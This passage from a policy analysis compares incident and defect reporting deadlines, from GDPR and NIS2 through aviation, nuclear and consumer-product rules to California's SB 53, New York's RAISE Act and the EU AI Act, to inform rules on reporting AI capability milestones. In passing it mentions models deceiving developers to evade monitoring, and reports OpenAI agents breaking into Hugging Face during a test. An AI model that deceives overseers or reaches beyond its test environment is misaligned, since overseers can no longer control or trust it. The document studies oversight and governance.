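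Some direct evidence of over-reporting comes from the months after the GDPR took effect. Dipple-Johnstone said in 2018 that the UK regulator was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line. In roughly a third of them, the organisation decided after talking to an officer that it did not have to report anything. He thought some companies were reporting everything to protect themselves. The law was new, so the share may have fallen since, and phone calls are weak evidence about the notices that companies file in writing.

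Over-reporting is a smaller problem for capability milestones than for data breaches, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while hundreds of thousands of organisations hold personal data. Even if every frontier developer sent a mistaken report each month, a few officials could read them all. The greater danger is that officials or the public might act on a false report. Keeping reports confidential and letting developers withdraw them easily would reduce that danger.

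### The proposal for 96 hours

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving controllers 96 hours to report a breach instead of 72, as part of a package of changes to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus. Controllers would have to notify the regulator only of breaches "likely to result in a high risk", whereas they must now report any breach unless a risk is unlikely (LexBlog, 2025). The GDPR already uses the higher standard to decide when a controller must tell the people affected.

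The change of threshold would matter more than the extra day. Tim Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), welcomed the 96-hour deadline but expected it to make very little difference for most companies. He argued that a first report will be general under either deadline, because companies need more than 96 hours to gather the details. If he is right, an extra day changes little when a short first notice is enough to meet the deadline.

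The regulators who receive the notices also support both changes. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, said the changes would reduce paperwork without weakening data protection, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*. This is better evidence of over-reporting than an industry complaint would be, because regulators seldom ask for less information.

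Regulators would lose some early signals, because companies tend to underestimate a breach in the first days. A June 2026 draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), kept the duty to record breaches below the new threshold. It also called for the EDPB to provide common lists of circumstances that do and do not amount to a high risk. Such lists would help AI developers too, by settling some hard cases before anyone had a reason to argue about them.

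The Commission carried out no impact assessment for the package, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The 96-hour deadline therefore seems to be based on little more measurement than the SEC's deadline of four business days.

The proposal was not yet law in late November 2026. The Council of the EU, which represents member governments, agreed its position on 21 October and kept both the 96 hours and the higher threshold, as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports. Negotiations could not start until the European Parliament adopted its own position, which it had not done by 24 November, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). In March, EU leaders had called for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026, but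 Lewis Silkin now gives their target as the end of 2027.

### Reasonable belief in the US critical-infrastructure act

The United States set the same 72-hour deadline for reporting cyberattacks on essential services. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 covers companies in fields such as energy, water, health care and communications. They must report a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of when they "reasonably believe" it has occurred. Congress also barred CISA from requiring reports any sooner. Some AI statutes also use 72 hours, and a bill called the AI Incident Reporting Act uses the same "reasonably believes" wording.

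A company that pays a ransom has only 24 hours to report the payment. The shorter window makes sense because the company knows when it paid and has nothing to investigate first. An AI rule could make the same distinction by giving developers a day or two to report events they control, such as the start of internal deployment, and longer to report conclusions they draw from evaluations.

In April 2024 CISA proposed a rule to carry out the act and explained what "reasonable belief" means. It accepted that a company may need some preliminary analysis before forming the belief, but expected this to take "hours, not days". It also expected technical experts to form the belief, whereas a company can leave the decision under Item 1.05 to its executives.

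CISA's timeframe of hours is realistic for an intrusion, where an expert can look for stolen passwords or encrypted files, but it would be too short for a capability evaluation that needs new test runs or trials with human participants. An AI rule could more easily copy CISA's choice of who must hold the belief. It could name the head of the evaluation team, who would usually reach a view earlier than the chief executive and have less to gain from delay.

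The act's reporting duties don't bind anyone until a final rule takes effect. CISA was due to finish the rule in October 2025, but a government schedule published that September moved the target to May 2026, and no final rule had appeared by the start of that year. The proposed rule covered more than 300,000 organisations, and companies objected to its breadth and to its overlap with other reporting laws. So four years after Congress set the 72-hour deadline, nobody had yet seen how companies would meet it.

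The act exempts companies' reports from public-records requests and limits how regulators can use the reports against them. These protections address much of the criticism of the SEC's public filings.

### Three deadlines in the NIS2 directive

The EU's NIS2 directive, a 2022 law on the cybersecurity of important services, requires companies to report significant incidents in three stages. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of the severity and effects. The final report, with the probable cause and the remedies, is due within a month of that notification.

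If a power company became aware of a significant incident on the morning of Monday 2 November 2026, it would have to send the early warning by Tuesday morning and the notification by Thursday morning. If it sent the notification on Thursday the 5th, the final report would be due by 5 December. If the incident were still going on then, the company would send a progress report, and then the final report within a month of dealing with it.

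Because the month is counted from the notification, a company that notifies early also has to submit its final report early. If the power company had sent its notification on the Tuesday, it would have had two fewer days to finish the final report. The loss is small, but counting every stage from when the company becomes aware of the incident would avoid it.

An early warning is useful only if someone can act on it. NIS2 requires the authority to respond, where possible within 24 hours, and to offer guidance if the company asks. It also provides that notifying does not by itself increase the company's liability. An AI rule would need both provisions, because a developer that reports a possible milestone on the first day has little reason to do so again if the agency stays silent for a month or treats the report as an admission of wrongdoing.

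Staged reports become a burden when several laws cover the same event. An attack on a hospital that exposes patients' records can trigger both NIS2 and the GDPR, which have different forms and recipients. The Commission wanted companies to send such reports through one EU-wide portal. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council would have each country run its own portal. American AI developers could face the same duplication if several states required reports of the same milestone. A shared form would let them write the report only once.

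## Aviation and nuclear safety reports, before and after analysis

Safety regulators can require a report as soon as someone suspects a fault, even though it may prove harmless, or only after someone has analysed it. European aviation law requires the report first, then gives the airline about three months to complete the analysis. The US rule on defective nuclear parts gives the manufacturer up to 60 days to analyse a possible defect before telling the government. An AI rule could use either order, and that choice would affect how long officials remain uninformed more than changing the deadline by a few days would.

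### Three days for the pilot and three for the airline

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* has applied since November 2015. It covers "occurrences", events that endanger an aircraft or people, or could if left uncorrected. The duty to report falls first on individuals, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, ground staff and the people who design and build aircraft. They must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of an occurrence, unless exceptional circumstances prevent it.

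An employee normally reports an occurrence to the employer. The employer must pass on the details as soon as possible, and no later than 72 hours after learning of the occurrence. The report goes to the national aviation authority, or to the EU's aviation safety agency if that agency approved the company.

Suppose a captain notices on the evening of Friday 4 September 2026 that the flaps on one wing are extending more slowly than those on the other. She lands safely and has until Monday evening to report it. If the airline first hears of the problem from her on Monday, it has until Thursday evening, 10 September, to tell the authority. If its analysis finds a safety risk, it must send any preliminary results, with the action it plans to take, by 7 October, 30 days after her report. The final results are due "in principle" by 7 December, three months after her report.

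The 30 days and the three months both run from the captain's report, so an airline has the same time for analysis whether it tells the authority on Monday or Thursday. This avoids the small disadvantage of giving early notice under the NIS2 directive.

The airline decides whether its analysis has found a risk, so it might send nothing after the first report. But the authority already knows about the flaps and can ask for the results of the analysis even if the airline has found no risk. A company has less to gain from a convenient conclusion when the regulator can ask how the company reached it.

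The report must give basic facts, such as the date, the place, the aircraft and what happened, but nobody has to establish the cause in the first six days. The airline also classifies the risk, and the authority reviews the classification. If neither the pilot nor the airline has supplied a detail, the authority can enter "unknown" and fill it in later, much as companies can send breach notices in phases under the GDPR.

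A list of reportable occurrences makes the captain's decision easier, because a pilot can usually check an event against it without working out how close the aircraft came to an accident. The European Commission sets out this list in a companion law, Implementing Regulation 2015/1018, according to *Regulation 376/2014*, an entry in the online aviation-safety library SKYbrary.

An AI rule could have a similar list of evaluation results, such as a model breaking into every computer in a named test of hacking skill. The engineer who ran the test would report the result within three days, and specialists would decide later whether the model had crossed the company's threshold. This would also settle whose observation counts, since the company's own deadline would start no later than the engineer's report. Because reports would come before analysis, some would be based on faulty tests.

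### Why just culture helps early reports

Early reports can incriminate the people who write them. The captain might have strained the mechanism by extending the flaps at too high a speed. On Friday evening she doesn't know whether she caused the problem or a worn part did. If she could lose her job over the report, she would have good reason to wait for the mechanics before filing it, or to leave out the speed.

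The European Union regulation deals with this through "just culture", the principle that nobody should punish front-line staff for actions or decisions consistent with their training and experience. Gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. If the authorities learn of an unintended breach only because someone reported it, they generally must not bring proceedings. The employer can't penalise the person on the basis of the report, and the national database must not contain the person's name.

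According to the regulation's preamble, someone who intentionally fails to make a required report should lose this protection if a colleague's report mentions them. So if the first officer reports the flaps and the captain deliberately doesn't, the captain is worse off than if she had reported her own mistake.

Denmark offers some evidence that such protection works. A 2001 law made reporting mandatory for air traffic controllers but promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the law to more than 900 in its first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an industry group called the Global Aviation Information Network. Incidents can't have become sixty times as common, so most of the increase must have come from events that controllers would previously not have reported. The protection can't explain all of the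 increase, because the duty to report was new as well.

The protection has limits, since national criminal law still applies and people harmed in an accident can still sue. The public also learns less, because each country's yearly safety review includes only combined, anonymous figures. A country may choose to release individual reports with the names removed, but passengers still may not find out which airline has a particular problem, such as trouble with its flaps.

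An engineer at an AI company who reports a high score is seldom admitting a mistake. The engineer is more likely to fear annoying a manager by delaying a launch, or looking foolish if the score is wrong. The ban on employer reprisals would therefore matter more than the protection from prosecution. Each aviation company must also write internal rules on just culture after consulting staff representatives, and each country must name a body that takes employees' complaints.

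Ball and Kokotajlo relied on whistleblowers to reveal what a company had concealed. The same employees would need less courage if reporting were a routine duty, because they could pass on a result without accusing anyone of hiding it.

### Immediate notice of accidents in the United States

In the United States, a federal regulation (49 CFR Part 830) requires aircraft operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) "immediately" of an accident or certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. The rule sets no deadline in hours, but it requires operators to use the quickest means available. The first notice includes details such as the location and the number of people hurt, and it describes the nature of the accident and the damage only as far as the operator knows them. A written report on an accident is due within 10 days.

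An operator must also notify the NTSB immediately if an aircraft is overdue and the operator believes it has been in an accident, even if no one has found the wreckage. If the aircraft is still missing after seven days, the operator must file the written report.

This approach works well for AI incidents such as the theft of a model's weights. It suits capability milestones less well, because it may take a specialist to recognize that a milestone has been reached, while a plane crash is usually obvious to the operator.

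### The manufacturer's determination

Aircraft manufacturers have a separate duty under 14 CFR 21.3. A manufacturer must tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a fault in its product if it "determines" that the fault has caused, or in some cases could cause, certain dangerous events. These include engine failure and a flight control fault that interferes with normal control of the aircraft. The report is due within 24 hours of the determination, or on the next working day if the deadline falls on a weekend or holiday.

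Twenty-four hours is a strict deadline, but the section sets no time limit for the manufacturer to make the determination. If the manufacturer decides that a fault could not lead to anything on the list, the 24 hours never begin. A fault can therefore be well known inside the company and go unreported without a missed deadline.

### The inoperative alert on the 737 MAX

A fault in Boeing's 737 MAX shows how this can happen. The aircraft has two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, known as the angle of attack. An alert reading "AOA Disagree" was supposed to appear in the cockpit when their readings differed greatly. The alert was part of the standard design, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which most buyers had not chosen.

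Boeing delivered the first 737 MAX in May 2017 and learned of the missing alert that August, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The company judged that the missing alert did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a 2020 software update. Meanwhile, it kept delivering aircraft with the problem and did not tell the FAA or the airlines.

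On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. One of its sensors had been giving a false reading. In November 2018, Boeing told the FAA that an alert was not working, more than a year after learning of the problem.

Flight-control software called MCAS acted on the false reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The missing alert did not directly cause the crash, but Indonesia's accident investigators listed it among the contributing factors in their final report of October 2019. The false reading had also occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. If the alert had appeared then, the crew could have recorded it, and mechanics might have found the badly calibrated sensor.

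After hearing of the fault, the FAA agreed with Boeing that the risk was low, though it said that earlier communication from Boeing could have reduced confusion among airlines. Information about a fault can therefore be useful to others even when a company honestly believes the fault is harmless. Lion Air's mechanics could have used the information even if the FAA had decided to do nothing.

The European rule might not have required a report of this fault either. For designers, Implementing Regulation 2015/1018 lists faults that have led or may lead to an "unsafe condition", so Boeing's judgement would have mattered there too. A list removes the need for judgement only when its entries describe things people can observe. A rule requiring manufacturers to report any safety alert that did not work would have covered this one, whatever Boeing thought of the danger.

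AI developers also decide whether their own products are dangerous enough to report. Anthropic concluded, with some hesitation, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research. A rule like 14 CFR 21.3 would not have required Anthropic to report that conclusion, but officials would probably want to know when a developer finds the question so close.

### Sixty days to evaluate a nuclear part

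US nuclear law explicitly lets a company analyse a problem before reporting it. Under 10 CFR Part 21, companies that build nuclear plants or supply parts for them must look into "deviations", where a part differs from the technical requirements in the purchase order, to find out whether they could create a "substantial safety hazard". The rule treats a deviation that could do so as a defect. eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect*, the government's online text of the rule, gives the time limits as of July 2026.

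Suppose a company finds that the steel in a batch of its valves is weaker than the customer ordered, and completes the document recording the problem on Thursday 4 June 2026. It must evaluate the problem as soon as practicable, and within 60 days at most, by Monday 3 August. If it concludes that day that the valves are defective, it has five working days, until 10 August, to inform a director or another responsible officer. An officer informed on 10 August must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within two days, by 12 August, preferably by fax, and send a written report within 30 days, by 9 September.

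The requirement to tell the NRC of a defect "within two days" is misleading on its own, because that deadline is the last step of a process that can take 69 days. The written report can arrive 97 days after the company recorded the problem.

The law behind the rule, the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, requires directors and officers to inform the NRC "immediately" once they have information reasonably indicating a defect. The NRC's 60 days come before that point. An AI bill could likewise require an immediate report and still allow months for the analysis before it.

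If the evaluation will take more than 60 days, the company must send the NRC a written interim report by day 60, describing the deviation and giving the date when the evaluation will end. In the example, this report would be due on 3 August. A company that is still unsure whether it has a defect must therefore write to the NRC nine days before a company that has just confirmed one has to call. A single limit for the first notice, counted from discovery, would remove this anomaly.

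The interim report is still the most useful part of the rule for AI. A developer could have a fixed number of days to investigate a suspicious result, after which it would have to report either its conclusion or that it had not reached one. It could not avoid informing officials by postponing the conclusion. An AI rule should also limit how late an end date the company may name for its investigation, which the NRC's version does not do.

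Part 21 starts the 60 days at discovery, which it defines as the completion of the document that first identifies the deviation, so a company that is slow to finish its paperwork also delays the deadline. A deadline counted from the time stamp on an evaluation log would be harder to postpone.

Part 21 puts analysis before reporting because parts often differ from the purchase order in small ways that could never hurt anyone, and the NRC would have little use for a report on every such difference. A supplier that cannot evaluate a deviation, perhaps because it does not know where in the plant its part will go, must tell its customers within five working days so that they can evaluate it. An AI developer without the expertise to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge could have a similar duty to call in a qualified evaluator.

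While the evaluation continues, the section does not require the valve company to stop shipping the valves or, unless it has to hand the evaluation over to its customers, to warn them. Other nuclear rules may require action, especially from a plant that already knows of the problem, but a plant that doesn't know might install one of the valves in July.

A plant operator must telephone the NRC within one, four or eight hours of various emergencies and other events. A report under those rules can also satisfy Part 21, according to another part of the eCFR. The NRC therefore hears about events at a plant within hours and about conclusions on the quality of a part within weeks. A capability milestone is closer to a conclusion about a part, except that the AI model may be in use inside the company throughout the evaluation.

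The reporting periods may soon change. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC 18 months to finish a "wholesale revision" of its regulations (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). One of the resulting proposals would "clarify and update" the reporting of defects, but the summary in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) mentions no new periods. The NRC kept the 60-day period and the interim report in Part 53, its newer set of reactor rules (eCFR).

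### Ten days for consumer products

Makers and sellers of consumer products have much less time. US law requires them to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission "immediately" about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, which 16 CFR 1115.14 defines as within 24 hours. The 24 hours start when the company has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that such a defect exists.

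If the information is unclear, the company may investigate first. The investigation should take no more than 10 days unless the company can show that it reasonably needs longer. Weekends and holidays don't count. Under the rule, information should normally take no more than five days to reach the person responsible for reporting.

For example, a company that makes space heaters receives a complaint about a melted plug on Monday 1 June 2026, and it reaches the responsible manager the same day. An investigation could run until Monday 15 June, and the report would be due the next day. If the complaint took the full five days to reach the manager, the deadline could move to 24 June, not counting the Juneteenth holiday on Friday 19 June.

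After the 10 days, the commission assumes that the company knows whatever a prompt and diligent investigation would have shown. A company that never examined the plug is treated as if it had found the defect. This handles deliberate slowness better than the ban on unreasonable delay in the SEC's cyber rule, because it attaches a specific consequence to a fixed date.

The same assumption would be harder to apply to AI. An engineer can examine a plug in an afternoon, and a second engineer will probably agree with the findings, but two teams of evaluators may get different results from the same model because one is better at eliciting its capabilities. A regulator would have to specify the tests and the effort expected of a diligent developer, or argue about them after every late report.

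A company that reports a product can deny in the same report that the product is defective. Developers would welcome this option, because reporting a result would be easier if they could say they doubt it means much than if the report read like a confession. Officials could still act on the report.

### The longest lawful delay

The table gives the longest time from the first sign of a problem to the first notice to the government, assuming each person or company takes all the time the rule allows.

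| Rule | Longest delay before the first notice | Who knows of an unconfirmed finding meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | 6 days after the individual becomes aware | The authority, from the first notice onwards |
| 49 CFR Part 830 | No fixed number, since notice must be immediate | The NTSB, almost from the start |
| 14 CFR 21.3 | No limit before the determination, then 24 hours | Only the manufacturer |
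| 10 CFR Part 21 | 69 days after discovery, or 60 if the evaluation is unfinished | Usually only the company, until the interim report |
| 16 CFR 1115.14 | 11 working days, or 16 if the news travels slowly, and more if the company can justify it | Only the company |

If an Anthropic engineer had noticed a reportable result on 24 February 2026, when wide internal use of Mythos Preview began, a rule with the European timetable would have required a report to officials by 2 March. Under the nuclear timetable, if the evaluation was unfinished, an interim report would not have been due until 25 April, 18 days after Anthropic announced the model publicly.

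Reporting before analysis, as in European aviation, has few drawbacks there because a mistaken report does little harm. The authority keeps it confidential, and nobody grounds a fleet over one slow flap. A mistaken report that a model can help build a biological weapon could alarm officials far more, and it might leak. Analyzing first, as in the nuclear industry, avoids many such alarms, but the AI company's staff may go on using the model for the whole 60 days. The valve company can lock its remaining valves in a storeroom while it tests them. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be to bar the company from giving additional staff access until it had reported.

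## Deadlines in the AI laws already enacted

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all set reporting deadlines for developers of frontier AI models. The states' deadlines apply to critical safety incidents, nearly all of which involve a death, an injury or enormous losses. The EU also gives developers two weeks to report that a model has become one of the most capable in the world, but in practice it judges this by the amount of computation used in training.

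### Fifteen days in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives a developer 15 days after "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 1047 had a 72-hour window for reporting incidents, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

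The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report when unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model leads to death or injury, and when a catastrophic risk results in actual harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

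Developers must report only one kind of incident even if it hurts no one. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer does not have to report such deception if it happens during an evaluation designed to bring it out.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. If a thief copied the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen, the theft would not count as a critical safety incident, and the developer would not have to report it under either deadline, until someone was hurt.

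The report needs only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Someone could write that in an afternoon, so the 15 days are useful mainly for investigating. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to, whereas a company that files an incomplete report under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K must add the missing facts.

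A large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same 15 days to report, but the penalty clause, which Kodama and Chen (2026) quote in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, names only large developers.

No incident report under SB 53 appears to have become public. The act exempts the reports from public-records requests, and the first annual summary, due on 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymous, combined information, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

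Developers may also have had nothing they were required to report. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reports. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no known case of AI agents breaking out of their test environments has clearly met the state definition.

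### Quarterly summaries of internal risk

SB 53's rules on internal use come closer to covering capability milestones. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.

Suppose a company sends a summary on 31 March 2027, and on 5 April its evaluation team finds that an internal model can break into well-defended computer networks. The next summary would be due around 30 June, 86 days after the finding. Even then, the company would have to mention the finding only if it was part of a risk assessment.

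The legislature wrote in the act's opening findings that prompt incident reports help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" and threaten the public. But the act does not list such a capability as a critical safety incident, so the state may learn of it only after it has done harm.

This gap follows from the act's design. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while the government checks their claims. Each large developer must publish a framework that describes its capability thresholds, but the state sets no thresholds and no deadline for reporting that a model has crossed one of the developer's.

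A developer could create that deadline itself, because SB 53 makes the commitments in a developer's framework binding. If a company promised to tell the state within 30 days of finding that an internal model had crossed a threshold, missing the deadline could cost it up to $1 million. The company could also delete the promise, as long as it published the revised framework and the reasons for the change within 30 days. A cautious lawyer would probably advise against making such a promise, since the act penalises companies for breaking one but not for declining to make one.

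Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments no later than the day they deploy a new model. Under SB 53, giving a model to even one outside company counts as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This is clearer than Anthropic's commitment, which doesn't define "public" deployment, but it still lets a company use a model internally for months before publishing anything about it.

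### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought the act closer to SB 53 but kept its shorter 72-hour deadline.

Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They must contain the same four pieces of information as in California, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. The state's Attorney General can enforce the act, but private individuals can't sue under it. Hochul announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

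Descriptions of New York's RAISE Act differ on when the 72-hour reporting period begins. The governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), counts from the "determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred. Her public announcement, as CIO Dive reported, counts from when the developer learned of the incident.

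Which event starts the clock could matter more than whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days. Suppose a developer discovers on Monday 4 January 2027 that its model may have caused an injury, and its lawyers conclude on Tuesday 19 January that this was a critical safety incident. New York's 72 hours would end on 7 January if counted from the discovery, or on 22 January if counted from the lawyers' conclusion. California's 15 days would end on 19 January if counted from the discovery, so a report could be due later in New York despite the shorter deadline.

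Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, it has a 72-hour reporting window and defines a critical safety incident essentially as California and New York do. A developer could therefore have to report one serious incident to three state governments. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead, and New York has a similar provision, but Congress has not enacted any of the bills that might create such a rule.

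The White House has asked for faster reports, but not through a statute. In October 2026 its new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The force then put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

### Two weeks after the EU's compute threshold

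Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, to notify the European Commission once the model meets the condition for systemic risk, or once the provider knows that it will. The provider must do so without delay, and within two weeks at most.

The model must have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can argue in its notice that a model above that threshold is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

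A developer can work out when a training run will pass the threshold by dividing the threshold by the combined speed of its chips. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10^18 and need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^25. If training begins on 1 September 2026, the model will pass the threshold late on 29 September, and two weeks after that is 13 October.

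The notice is due earlier, because the company can do this calculation before training starts. If it settled the training plan on 17 August, it knew then that the model would pass the threshold, so it must notify the Commission within two weeks, by 31 August, the day before training begins. If broken chips later slow the run, the company can use its logs to recalculate when the model passes the threshold, and an inspector with the same logs should get nearly the same answer.

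Nobody can calculate in this way when a model will become able to help make a biological weapon. If the version from 10 September fails a test for the ability and the version from 24 September passes, the model may have gained the ability at any time in between, or it may have had it on the 10th and failed because the testers elicited it poorly. The company knows the date of the test that the model passed, so that date is a better start for the reporting period than the day the ability appeared.

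However, the Commission learns little about a model's danger from a notice based on compute. The developer has to show that the model meets the condition, but not whether it can find security flaws or plan an attack. A model can also become more dangerous without much extra training, for example when someone connects it to better tools.

The rule may also not cover models used only internally. Kodama and Chen note that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that planned to keep a model for its own research could argue that it did not have to notify the Commission, however much computation the training took.

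A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, far above any single penalty in California or New York.

### Incident deadlines in the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show compliance, sets deadlines in days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter that contains these deadlines. Meta has not, so it must show its compliance another way.

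Kodama and Chen list four deadlines, which depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The time runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. It must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

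Allowing more time to report a death than a power cut makes sense because a power cut can spread while officials wait, and they can often do something about it, whereas a report of a death mainly helps to prevent another. The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems set the same deadlines of two, ten and 15 days, which suggests that the drafters borrowed them.

The EU's five-day deadline covers theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. If a company discovered on 4 March 2027 that a thief had copied its weights, it would have to tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by 9 March. It would not have to tell California unless the theft led to death or injury.

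The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The first report can therefore be brief, as under the NIS2 directive, with the analysis left to later reports.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. They also find it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, since the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it. The Commission's guidance does include cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. A developer that relied on the Act's narrower definition might therefore have reported nothing without missing a deadline.

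### Model reports and framework updates

The Code of Practice also has deadlines that depend on what a model can do. Before placing a model on the EU market, a signatory must give the AI Office a model report that describes the model's risks and explains why the company finds them acceptable. The company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it acts in good faith and supplies an interim version.

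The company must update the report if it has reason to believe that its argument for accepting the risks no longer holds. One example in the Code is a material change in the model's capabilities, whether through further training or access to new tools. If the company plans the change, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. If it learns something new about a model already on the market, it has a "reasonable" time to complete the update and then five business days to send it to the AI Office. For its most capable models, it must generally provide an updated report at least every six months.

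Suppose a company learns on Monday 1 March 2027 that customers can get a released model to write working computer viruses. It spends six weeks reassessing the risk, confirms the updated report on Monday 12 April and sends it by Monday 19 April. The weakness of the five-business-day deadline is that it starts only when the company finishes the report, and the US nuclear rule has the same weakness.

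A signatory must also have a safety framework with risk tiers, at least some of which it defines by capability. It must send the framework and any update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming them. The framework must estimate when the company will develop a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached. The AI Office therefore gets a forecast of the milestone, but the company has no fixed deadline for reporting that it has reached it.

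### The nearest thing to a capability deadline

Article 52 is the only provision in these laws that formally sets a deadline for reporting that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Its condition is a level of capability, and training computation only creates a presumption that a model has reached it. If a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations matched the best models in the world, its developer would arguably have two weeks to notify the Commission. But the condition concerns overall ability compared with other models, so it would be hard to say on which day the model met it.

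None of the four laws gives a developer a fixed number of days after an evaluation to report that a model has gained a particular dangerous ability. The last column of the table shows whether such a finding would lead to a report if the model had not yet harmed anyone.

| Rule | Trigger | Time allowed | Would finding a dangerous ability lead to a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No, unless the model also deceived its developer outside a test for deception |
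| SB 53, internal use | A date on the schedule | Every three months, or another schedule the developer chooses | Yes, if it is part of a risk assessment |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from learning of the incident or from a determination | No, on essentially the same definition |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | No, on essentially the same definition |
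| EU AI Act, Article 52 | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider knows it will | Not by itself |
| Code of Practice, incidents | Serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after awareness of the model's involvement | No |
| Code of Practice, model reports | Reason to doubt the earlier judgement of risk | A reasonable time, then five business days | Yes, for a model already on the market |

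The closest existing requirements to a deadline for reporting capability milestones are SB 53's quarterly summary, for models in internal use, and the Code of Practice's updated model report, for released models. A legislature could add a milestone deadline to SB 53 with one sentence requiring an extra summary within a fixed number of days after an evaluation shows that a model may have crossed a threshold in the developer's own framework. The developer would already have defined the threshold, and the state already has a confidential channel for the summaries.

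### Twelve weeks in Australia

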